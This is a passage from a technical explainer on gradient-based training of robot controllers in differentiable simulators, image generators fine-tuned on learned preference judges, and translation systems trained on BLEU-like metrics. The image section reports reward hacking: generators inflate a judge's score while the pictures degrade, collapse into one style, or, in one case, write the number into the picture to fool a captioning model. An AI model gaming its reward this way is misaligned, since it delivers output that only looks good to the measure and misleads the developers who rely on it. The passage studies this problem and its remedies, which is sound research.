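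Smaller changes may do little damage. Verma and colleagues trained simulated call schedulers for budgets between 2 and 80 calls a week and tested each with a budget of 20. The mismatch lowered estimated engagement by at most 6 per cent. They did not test changes in what a call achieves or in which women join the programme, and either could matter more than the number of calls.

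## Robot control through a differentiable simulator: exact gradients that mislead

A walking robot chooses new motor commands about 50 times a second, and each choice changes the robot's position for the next one. The program that makes these choices, called a policy, is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's joint angles and speeds. Developers train it in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, and score it with a reward such as the distance walked. Most use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which relies on the score-function gradient. PPO needs only the rewards, so it works with any simulator, but Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, note that training often takes billions of simulated steps.

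A differentiable simulator promises to do the same with far fewer. Let s be the state of the robot, meaning the positions and velocities of all its parts, and a the motor command. At each step t the simulator computes

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

and f is a program that automatic differentiation can handle like any other. Reverse mode can then carry the derivative of the distance walked back through every step to the policy's parameters. Inside the simulator, the training objective and the success measure are the same function, so there is no surrogate gap. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several simulators of this kind, including Brax, MuJoCo's JAX version and NVIDIA's Warp. Early attempts to train walking robots with them often did worse than PPO, even though the derivatives were correct.

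### Gradients that grow with every step

An early command affects the final state through every step in between. By the chain rule, its effect is a product of Jacobians, one for each step:

∂s(T)/∂s(k) = ∂s(T)/∂s(T−1) × … × ∂s(k+1)/∂s(k)

If each step multiplies a small disturbance by 1.1, then 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, multiply it by about 13,800. With a factor of 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to 0.00003 of its size and the gradient vanishes. A Jacobian is a matrix, and the size of its largest eigenvalue roughly corresponds to this factor. In a chaotic system, nearby starting states move apart exponentially, so the product of the Jacobians explodes. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that this also happens in recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back in as input, whenever their internal state settles into chaotic motion.

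The huge derivative is correct, but only for tiny changes. At a slope of 13,800 metres per unit, changing a parameter by 0.01 would move the robot 138 metres, which no robot could do in two seconds. The true curve rises steeply for a very short distance and then falls.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured the problem on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in Brax. The loss changed smoothly with the policy's parameters when the simulation ran for a few steps, but jumped up and down when it ran for many. Averaging over the policy's random choices made the loss much smoother, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

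They then tried to train Ant by differentiating through 400 steps and found no useful policy, despite an extensive search of the settings. Cutting the gradient off at regular intervals produced a walking robot only for a narrow range of interval lengths. With shorter intervals the robot usually lunged a short way and stayed on its feet, and with longer ones training failed. Clipping the gradient (shrinking it when it gets too large) did not help at any setting they tried. PPO easily beat all these attempts.

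It may seem odd that PPO wins while ignoring the derivatives. Metz and colleagues illustrate why with a shallow bowl covered in ripples:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

They add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x, which smooths out fast ripples, and estimate the gradient of the average. At x = 0 with w = 10, a single pathwise sample has a variance of 0.02 and a single score-function sample has a variance of 0.16, so the pathwise gradient is better. With w = 100, the ripples are ten times as steep but no higher. The pathwise variance rises to 5.1, but the score-function variance is only 0.17 because it depends on the ripples' height, not their slope.

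### A ball that may or may not clear a wall

Contact causes a different problem, which can appear in a single step. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) study it in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* using simple systems, including a ball thrown towards a wall.

Suppose a robot throws a ball towards a wall 6 metres away, and its score is the distance the ball travels. The robot aims to throw 9 metres, and its throws vary around that distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A throw of 10 metres or more clears the wall. Any shorter throw hits the wall and drops at its foot, so it scores 6 metres.

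Aiming slightly further adds the same distance to a throw that clears the wall, so its exact gradient is 1, but adds nothing to a throw that hits the wall, so its gradient is 0. About 16 per cent of throws clear the wall, so the exact gradients average 0.16. But aiming further also turns some hits into clears, and each of these gains 4 metres. The probability density of throws at the 10-metre mark is 0.24 per metre, so the gradient of the average score is 0.16 + 4 × 0.24 ≈ 1.13, about seven times the average of the exact gradients. No single throw's derivative contains the second term, so averaging more throws will not recover it. The score-function gradient includes this term because it compares the scores of different throws.

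The average exact gradient can even have the wrong sign. A robot slides a box towards an edge 10 metres away, and its score is the distance the box travels, or zero if the box falls off. If the robot aims at 9 metres with the same spread, the average exact gradient is +0.84, but the true gradient of the expected score is −1.58, so gradient ascent using the average exact gradient would push the box over the edge.

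Many simulators replace such jumps with steep but continuous ramps. With a ramp 1 centimetre wide at the top of the wall, the pathwise gradient becomes correct on average, but only because about one throw in 400 lands on the ramp and has a gradient of about 400. In a batch of 100 throws, there is a 78 per cent chance that none lands on the ramp. The estimate is then about 0.16 again, and the variance within the batch does not reveal that the ramp was missed. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

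In the experiments, the pathwise gradient stalled in the flat region of the wall problem, while the score-function gradient found the best throw. In a task where one block pushed another, the pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient when the contact behaved like a soft spring, with a stiffness of 10, but worse at a stiffness of 1,000. In another task, a policy with 21 parameters controlled a paddle for 200 steps to bounce balls to a target. The policy missed many of the balls when trained with the pathwise gradient, but returned them successfully when trained with the score-function gradient.

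### Short horizons, soft contact and mixed gradients

The most widely used remedy for exploding gradients is to differentiate through a short stretch and estimate the rest. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, introduced a method called SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic). It maximises

r(0) + γr(1) + … + γ^(h−1) r(h−1) + γ^h V(s(h))

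where r is the reward at each step and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. V is a second network, trained to predict the total reward still to come from a given state. With h = 32, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies to only 21.

Differentiating through a full 1,000-step run of a simulated humanoid gave a gradient with a norm above a million. SHAC trained the same humanoid successfully. Its largest advantage came on a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles, where it needed about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulated steps to match the reward PPO reached after more than ten hours. On Ant, Xu and colleagues tried values of h from 4 to 128 and got the best results with 16 and 32. Without V the method failed, because the policy ignored everything beyond the end of the window.

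V is a learned surrogate, like the networks that imitate edit distance, and its errors bring back some of the surrogate gap. A longer window reduces the reliance on V but makes the gradients less stable. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) adjusts the window's length during training to avoid stiff contacts.

Xu and colleagues also softened the contact by modeling the ground as a damped spring, so the force on a foot grows gradually as it sinks in. This makes the gradient more useful but changes the physics.

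A third remedy is to average the two estimators, giving more weight to the less noisy one. If the pathwise gradient has variance V₁, the score-function gradient has variance V₀, and their errors are uncorrelated, the weighted average with the lowest variance gives the pathwise gradient a weight of V₀/(V₀ + V₁). With the variances of 4 and 30 from the earlier example of y², that weight is 0.88 and the average has a variance of 3.5, lower than that of either estimator.

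This rule fails in the wall example. After subtracting a baseline of 6 metres from each score, the score-function gradient has a variance of 8.1 and the pathwise gradient 0.13, so the rule gives 98 per cent of the weight to the pathwise gradient, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce the pathwise weight when the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance. This worked in their experiments, but Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that the tolerance needed separate tuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million.

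Onoda and colleagues confirmed the bias in the simple systems, then tested whether it matters for simulated robots. They made the ground 10 times as stiff as usual for Ant and 50 times as stiff for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Used alone, both estimators performed poorly on Ant, while the score-function gradient outperformed the pathwise gradient on Hopper. Combining the two, weighted by variance separately for each time step and motor, gave the best results on both robots without any test for jumps. Suh and colleagues' bias correction brought no further improvement, which suggests that variance was the main obstacle on these tasks.

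### Where simulator gradients now beat sampling

SHAC's gradients can still explode when it trains a full humanoid with realistic contact. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motors, to imitate 40 recordings of human movement. SHAC halts when the gradient's norm exceeds a million, and all three SHAC runs in the main comparison halted within about four minutes of training. Some other runs lasted longer but also halted. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) was therefore too optimistic for this setting when it described exploding gradients and empirical bias as problems that SHAC had "largely solved".

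In one run that Lu and Chen examined, a single sample stopped training. Its gradient was 2.2 billion times the median of the 131,072 gradients in its batch. If all the others were near the median, it would contribute about 17,000 times as much to the average as the rest combined. Such gradients arise, for example, when the robot's feet nearly touch, because the direction of the contact force then changes extremely fast. Clipping the average does not help, since it shrinks the useful gradients along with the bad one. Lu and Chen instead clip each sample's gradient at every step of the backward pass, to three times the batch median. They also use each batch for several small updates, because simulator gradients take a lot of computation.

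The table gives the average score for imitating the recordings, where 1 is the maximum. All the methods ran on the same simulator.

| Method | After 1 hour | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SHAC, clipping large gradients instead of halting | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ∇Mimic | 0.85 | 0.88 |

∇Mimic reached 0.82 in 20 minutes. PPO was still at 0.70 after six hours, although Lu and Chen ran this version only once. SHAC also beat PPO by a wide margin once it no longer halted, so most of ∇Mimic's advantage over PPO came from the simulator's gradients, not the new clipping. SuperMimic, which differentiates through a neural network trained to imitate the simulator, reportedly reached 0.82 within 1.2 hours on a different GPU. Such a network gives smooth, bounded gradients, but they are gradients of an approximation to the simulator.

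More exact derivatives did not always help. Lu and Chen's simulator sets some geometric derivatives to zero when parts of the robot are less than a millimetre apart, because the true values are unbounded there. It also treats the set of active contacts as fixed, so its gradient omits the effect of a contact appearing or disappearing, much like the exact gradients in the wall example. Training still worked, which fits Onoda and colleagues' finding that variance matters more than bias on many robot tasks.

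Imitation is a favourable case, however, because the reward measures at every step how close the robot is to the recorded pose, so the gradient nearly always points towards that pose. A robot placing a cup on a shelf might get a reward only at the end, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Lu and Chen warn that simulator gradients may not help when the reward comes seconds later. Both the physics and the reward must also be differentiable, which PPO does not require. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), a system for training four-legged robots, notes this requirement and adds that most published walking policies trained with simulator gradients are slow.

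### From the simulator to a real robot

Lu and Chen checked their derivatives against finite differences of MuJoCo, a standard simulator, and found a median relative error of about one part in 100,000. This check compares two programs, so it doesn't show whether a real G1 moves as MuJoCo predicts, and Lu and Chen have not yet run their policies on one. A policy can exploit a simulated floor that is too soft or a simulated motor that is too strong, and an exact gradient will lead it to do so faster. This is a goal gap, because developers want a robot that walks in the world but measure how well it walks in a simulator.

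Softening the contact to get better gradients can widen this gap. Aditya and colleagues used a simulator that multiplies the contact force by

1/(1 + e^(−κd))

where d is the depth to which a foot has sunk into the ground, negative if the foot is above it, and κ sets the stiffness. If d is in metres and κ is 50, a foot hovering 1 centimetre above the floor already gets a factor of 0.38. With κ at 300 the factor is 0.05. They trained the G1 to run, jump, fight and dance at three stiffness levels, then tested every policy five times in MuJoCo, which here stood in for reality.

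| Stiffness κ in training | Falls in 20 runs | How much deeper the feet sank in training than in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

At the highest stiffness, ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward. Aditya and colleagues avoided this stall by averaging over similar contacts. When a foot hits the ground with a force above 400 newtons, their program simulates ten copies of the robot with slightly shifted foot positions and speeds. It runs them for two control steps, averages their states at each step and continues from the average. The gradient then depends less on the exact moment and angle of one impact. The modified method reached a reward similar to PPO's in less than a tenth as many simulated steps.

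In MuJoCo, the resulting policies followed the running and fighting recordings more closely than PPO's did. Their average position error was 34 centimetres against PPO's 43 for running, and 14 against 34 for fighting. For the jump, PPO had a slightly lower error, 18.0 centimetres against 18.6, even though its robot never left the ground. Position error alone therefore does not show whether a robot has learned to jump.

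Policies trained with simulator gradients have also worked on real machines. *DiffContact* (2026) reports walking policies that transferred directly to hardware, and cites earlier successes with quadrotors, which avoid the contact problem because they fly. Aditya and colleagues ran all their policies on a real G1 without further training and believe this is the first such transfer to a humanoid. They offer videos of the robot performing the motions as qualitative evidence, but give no error measurements or failure rates for the hardware. Developers who use PPO have more experience with transfer. They commonly vary properties such as friction and mass at random during training, a practice called domain randomisation, which *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) credits with helping policies work on hardware. The developer still has to choose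 ranges that include the real values.

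## Image generators trained through a learned judge

Nobody has a formula for whether people will like a picture, whereas a simulator can compute how far a robot walked. Someone who asks for a picture of a raccoon washing dishes wants a raccoon, dishes, the right number of paws and a pleasing composition, but could not say how much each counts. Developers can ask people which of two pictures they prefer, but a person's answer has no derivative, and training needs far more answers than people can give.

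Most image generators are diffusion models, which are first trained on an objective that has little to do with which pictures people prefer. Developers add random noise to pictures from the web and train a network to estimate the noise, with squared error as the loss. The network learns to produce pictures like those in its training data, many of which are badly framed or have the wrong caption. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note that fitting the data more closely often makes the pictures look worse.

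### Judges trained on human choices

A learned judge is a network that predicts human ratings. One of the simplest, the LAION aesthetic predictor, learned from 176,000 picture ratings from 1 to 10. It does not take the prompt into account, so a beautiful picture of the wrong animal can get a high score.

Preference models take both the prompt and the picture. For Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, annotators ranked several pictures for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs with a known winner. If f(T, x) is the judge's score for picture x and prompt T, and people preferred x₁ to x₂, the training program minimises

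−ln sigmoid(f(T, x₁) − f(T, x₂))

With a score difference of 1, the judge gives x₁ a 73 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. Two later judges, HPSv2 and PickScore, were trained on other collections of human choices. All these judges are ordinary neural networks, so automatic differentiation can compute how the score changes with each pixel.

ImageReward gave the higher score to the picture people preferred in 65.1 per cent of test pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Two annotators agreed on 65.3 per cent, so the judge is roughly as good as one more annotator. But people disagree on about a third of the pairs, and a single score can only represent some average of their tastes. The test pictures also came from generators that had not been trained on ImageReward. Like the learned surrogates for edit distance, the judge may be less reliable on the unfamiliar pictures that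 a generator produces after training on its score.

### Differentiating through the denoising steps

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and typically takes about 50 steps to turn it into a picture. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε in the current picture x(t), and the program computes

x̂ = (x(t) − σ(t)ε) / α(t)

x(t−1) = α(t−1)x̂ + σ(t−1)ε

Here x̂ is the current guess at the finished picture, and α and σ are fixed numbers that set how much picture and how much noise each step contains. Suppose a pixel has the value 1.1, α goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and σ from 0.8 to 0.6. The pixel moves to 1.05 if the network estimates the noise at 0.9, and to 1.00 if it estimates 1.0. Every operation is smooth, and the only randomness is the noise at the start, so the training program can send the pathwise gradient of the judge's score back through the steps to the network's weights.

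Backpropagating through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that training Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, needs about 20 GB for a single step and would need about 1 TB for all 50. Their method, AlignProp, reduces this to 15 GB in two stages.

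Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA. Training changes only B and A. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an inner width of 8 leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. In AlignProp, LoRA cut the trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved memory use. Checkpointing provided the remaining memory savings but roughly doubled the computation for each training step.

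Developers can also stop the backward pass early. Xu and colleagues did this in ReFL, the first method to use a judge's gradient to update a diffusion model's weights. They had noticed that ImageReward's scores distinguished good pictures from bad ones after about 30 of 40 denoising steps. ReFL therefore stops denoising at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture directly from there, and differentiates only that one step.

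In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues compared different numbers of steps in their method, DRaFT. They trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 and measured its HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Steps differentiated, out of 50 | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
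| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, averaged over extra noise (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

The full gradient did worst because, much as in robot simulators, it exploded as the chain of steps got longer. Clipping helped only partly. Differentiating a single step was enough to change the whole process because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the new weights for only the last few steps, the pictures hardly changed. A substantial difference required using them for at least 10 to 20 steps.

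The three teams disagree about how far back the gradient should go. Xu and colleagues found that training on only the last step was unstable and gave bad results, but in DRaFT it slightly outperformed ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues draw the number of steps at random between 0 and 50. After 100 passes through the data, this gave an HPSv2 score equivalent to 0.330, compared with 0.291 for one step and 0.314 for ten. Clark and colleagues' one-step version reached 0.347 on a slightly different set of prompts, so a short gradient can evidently work well with the right settings and enough training.

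### Training on the score alone

DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, trains the same kind of model with the score-function gradient. It uses a version of the denoising process that adds fresh noise at every step, so each step draws from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. Its log-probability is easy to compute, and the gradient is

∇J = E[r × Σ ∇log p(x(t−1) | x(t))]

where r is the judge's score for the finished picture and the sum runs over the steps. Since r needs no derivative, Black and colleagues could also train on the size of the compressed image file, or on how well a language model's description of the picture matched the prompt.

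When the judge is differentiable, training with the pathwise gradient is much faster. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 on the LAION predictor after 50,000 pictures had been judged, according to its developers, who had corrected a bug in their original experiment. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the same predictor's score more than 200 times as fast. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs, and AlignProp reached a given HPSv2 score in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. After equal numbers of passes through the data, AlignProp had raised the aesthetic score for animals not used in training from 5.64 to 8.71, and DDPO had raised it to 6.82.

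People also preferred AlignProp's pictures, more often for image quality than for how well they matched the prompt. In 500 comparisons of image quality for each pair of methods, they chose AlignProp's pictures over the original model's 79 per cent of the time and over DDPO's 82 per cent. When asked which picture matched the prompt better, they chose AlignProp's 66 and 64 per cent of the time, respectively.

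Score-function training has since become more effective. Many newer generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the starting noise normally determines the whole path to the picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise along the path without changing the overall distribution of pictures at any stage. For each prompt, it generates a group of pictures, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also takes 10 denoising steps during training instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final score.

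Flow-GRPO raised the share of pictures with the right objects, colours and positions from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval, a test that an object detector marks automatically. It also raised the accuracy of text in pictures from 59 to 92 per cent. It trained on a count of objects and an edit distance, neither of which has a useful gradient, so ReFL or DRaFT could not have trained on them directly. A developer could first train a differentiable surrogate for such a score, as one method described in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) does. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats differentiating through the sampler and estimating a policy gradient as alternative ways to train flow models.

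### When training continues

With more training, the images from any of these methods can become alike. Clark and colleagues found that the images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar ones that scored highly. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through all 50 steps, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the data.

This collapse can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. The objective is the average score of individual pictures, so it doesn't reward variety. Suppose the generator can answer a prompt with two good pictures that score 8.0 and 7.9. Drawing each half the time gives an average of 7.95, while always drawing the first gives 8.0. Flow-GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 7.9 and 8.0 then change the weights as much as scores of 2 and 8, even if the small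 difference doesn't matter to a viewer.

The pictures can also get worse while the judge's score rises. Researchers call this reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation. *GARDO* (2025) formally defines it as occurring when a generator that maximises the average of the judge's score, R̃, has a lower average true score, R, than the original generator had. Nobody can compute R, so researchers have to ask people or use other judges.

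Xu and colleagues used human comparisons to test RAFT, a method that generates pictures, keeps those with the highest ImageReward scores and trains the generator on them. People preferred the new pictures to the original model's in 49.9 per cent of comparisons after one round, 30.9 per cent after two and 21.0 per cent after three. The figure was 58.8 per cent for ReFL, which was trained on the same judge for a single pass through the data. RAFT does not use the judge's gradient, so this kind of decline can happen without it. But training a generator on its own pictures can also spread its existing faults, and the experiment does not separate that effect from errors in the judge.

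Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the score used in training and the scores from two other learned judges, ImageReward and DeQA, which rates image quality. Before training, the average scores were 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Training score | Penalty | Before | After | DeQA after | ImageReward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
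| Objects (GenEval) | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects (GenEval) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on objects or text made the pictures much worse by both of the other judges. Training on PickScore without the penalty raised both scores, but the pictures converged on a single style. Different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures, a lack of variety that a judge cannot detect when it scores one picture at a time.

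The same problem affects recent direct-gradient training. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that DRaFT-LV raised scores from HPSv2.1, the judge it trained on, while other judges' scores and the pictures' visible quality fell. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns among the usual symptoms, and calls the problem unresolved.

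### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The standard way to make one is to compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels and use it to adjust them. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp start with the same calculation, then backpropagate the gradient to the generator's weights.

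Small changes to a picture can have a large effect on the judge's score because a picture has so many pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose each is between 0 and 1, and the judge's score has a derivative of 0.001 or −0.001 with respect to each. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would be hard to see, but if the derivatives stayed the same, the score would rise by 7.9, which is most of the range on a scale from 1 to 10.

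A generator usually can't change each pixel independently, so the errors it finds in the judge tend to involve things it can draw. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier as the judge, giving the generator prompts such as "mouse" and training it to produce pictures that the classifier would label as cats. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, because this classifier relies heavily on texture. A generator trained the same way with an aesthetic predictor can just as easily learn to produce a texture or colour that the predictor overrates, which the developer doesn't want.

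Sampling can also find such errors, but more slowly. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train an image generator to draw a given number of animals, with a language model describing each picture. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the language model relied on the text rather than the number of turtles.

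### Keeping the generator close to the original

The oldest remedy is to stop training early. Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated. But someone has to notice the deterioration, and it may start at different times for different prompts. When they trained on ImageReward and checked with the LAION predictor, the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 judged pictures for "four wolves in the park", but not for three other prompts.

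A penalty for leaving the original model acts during training. Flow-GRPO subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution has moved from the old one. For a generator that can produce any distribution, the best probability of a picture x is then proportional to

p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p(x) is its probability under the original model. In the example with scores of 8.0 and 7.9, suppose the original model drew both pictures equally often. With β = 1, the best generator draws the first 52.5 per cent of the time, so most of the variety survives. With β = 0.01 it draws the first more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore has to be strong relative to the differences in score that don't matter.

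In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty prevented almost all of the loss in quality and preserved variety in style, while lowering accuracy by at most 0.01 or PickScore by at most 0.1. Training took longer, and some prompts still produced flawed images. They conclude that the penalty does more than stopping training early would, because the model reached the same high score with better pictures. But their evidence on quality consists of automatic scores, some from judges that have much in common.

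Clark and colleagues got a different result with direct gradients. They trained on HPSv2, used PickScore to check for over-optimisation, and found that scaling down the LoRA weights after training worked better than early stopping or a divergence penalty. Multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model part of the way back to the original. As with the thresholds in medical imaging, a developer can try many values without training again. Clark and colleagues applied their penalty only to the last denoising step, which may be one reason it worked less well than Flow-GRPO's.

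Attempts to restore variety directly were less successful. Randomly switching off up to 95 per cent of the units in the aesthetic judge did not prevent the collapse. Rewarding differences between pictures in the same batch made them more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make them look overly stylised.

### Several judges, and better ones

Adding a second judge makes some of the first judge's errors harder to exploit, because a picture has to score well with both. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several systems that combine judges, including one that uses a preference model, an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture. Clark and colleagues trained a model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The trained model almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when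 asked, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained model also added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Judges can share errors. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the network OpenCLIP-H and learned from people choosing between generated pictures. But their scores are not interchangeable. In the DRaFT experiments, training one step on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement between the people whose choices trained the two judges, and some is probably over-optimisation, but these numbers don't show how much each contributes. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which also trains on several judges, counts a rise in their scores as reward hacking if people think the images have got worse.

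Another approach makes a single judge harder to exploit. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* observes that judges are least reliable where their score changes sharply. Without retraining the judge, it therefore takes the gradient from a flattened version that responds less to small changes in the picture or in the judge's weights. In the paper's comparison with DRaFT-LV, this raised the scores from other judges as well as from the one used for training.

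Retraining the judge would address the cause more directly. People would compare the generator's newest pictures, including those with suspiciously high scores, and the judge would learn from their answers before the generator's training resumed. Clark and colleagues argue that methods such as DRaFT can help by quickly exposing a judge's flaws. Each round needs new human work, though. The preference models stayed fixed in ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp, DDPO and Flow-GRPO, so those results don't measure how much retraining would help.

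A judge of video has to assess more than a judge of still pictures, because people also care whether movement is smooth and objects stay the same from one moment to the next. Liu and colleagues expect these aims to compete and to require careful weighting. Each round of training and each check for over-optimisation also takes more computation, because video takes far more to generate.

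## Machine translation: training on the metric and asking human readers

A word can't change slightly as a pixel can, so developers of translation systems can't send a judge's gradient back into the system as developers of image generators do, even when the judge is a neural network. They have to sample whole translations, score them, and make the better ones more probable. Researchers have been doing this for about ten years and have often asked people to rate the results as well, so we can compare changes in the metric with readers' ratings.

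### BLEU and the gradient of a sampled translation

BLEU, for many years the most popular automatic measure of translation quality, compares a system's output with a reference, which is a translation by a professional. It computes p₁, the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄, the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

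where B is below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The ferry leaves at nine tonight". The output "The ferry leaves at ten tonight" matches it on five of six words, three of five word pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 0.54. "The ferry departs at nine tonight" means the same as the reference, but none of its four-word sequences match, so its score is 0. Researchers avoid such zeros by counting matches over a whole set of test sentences, but the output with the wrong time still adds more matches to the total than the one with the synonym.

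BLEU counts matches, so like accuracy it has no useful gradient. Replacing it with a smooth score would not be enough, because the system computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one, and this choice would still block the gradient.

Automatic differentiation can still handle the probability of a translation. The system writes one word at a time, so the log-probability of a translation Y of the source sentence X is a sum over its words:

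log P(Y | X) = Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)

Ordinary training raises this sum for the reference, which amounts to minimising cross-entropy word by word. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, point out that a system trained this way never sees its own mistakes, so it does not learn which wrong translations are better than others. To train on a reward r(Y) instead, developers can use the score-function gradient:

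∇J = E[(r(Y) − b) × Σ ∇log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)]

where b is a baseline. The reward enters only as a number, and every word in the translation gets the same weight. If the system gave "ten" a probability of 0.2 and the whole sentence scored 0.1 above the baseline, training pushes the raw score of "ten" up by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The wrong word benefits from the right words around it, and only many samples can correct this.

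### A group of four translations

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is the method that Flow-GRPO adapted to pictures. Here the group consists of several translations of the same sentence, and each one gets a normalised score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

We can use GLEU as the reward in this example. Wu and colleagues designed it because BLEU works badly on single sentences. To compute GLEU, we count the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference. We divide this count by the total number of one- to four-word sequences in the output, then separately by the total in the reference, and take the lower result. The reference about the ferry has 18 of these sequences.

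| Sampled translation | Matching sequences | GLEU | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves at ten tonight | 11 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| The ferry departs at nine tonight | 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Tonight the ferry sails at nine | 7 | 0.39 | −0.45 |
| Ferry goes tonight at nine | 5 | 0.28 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.12. Training on this group would raise the probability of the first translation the most, although it is the only one that would make a passenger miss the ferry. It would also lower the probability of the third, which has nothing wrong with it.

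For each translation, GRPO then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the translation's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the program sampled it. At the first update ρ is 1, and the gradient of ρA is A × ∇log P, the score-function gradient with normalised scores. Sampling is slow, so the program may use the same group for several updates, and clipping keeps these from changing the probabilities too much. With ε = 0.2, raising the first translation's probability by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further. The last term, βD, penalises moving away from the original model, as in Flow-GRPO.

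### Google's experiment with BLEU

Wu and colleagues tested reward training on Google's new neural translation system, using a simpler version of the score-function gradient than GRPO, which did not yet exist. They trained the system on reference translations until it stopped improving, then continued with GLEU as the reward. They subtracted the average score of 15 sampled translations from each translation's score, and kept a small share of the original objective to stabilise training.

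Reward training raised the average BLEU of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92, and that of their ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16. The English-to-German ensemble gained only 0.10, and single English-to-German models scored slightly worse on the test set.

People fluent in both languages then rated French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

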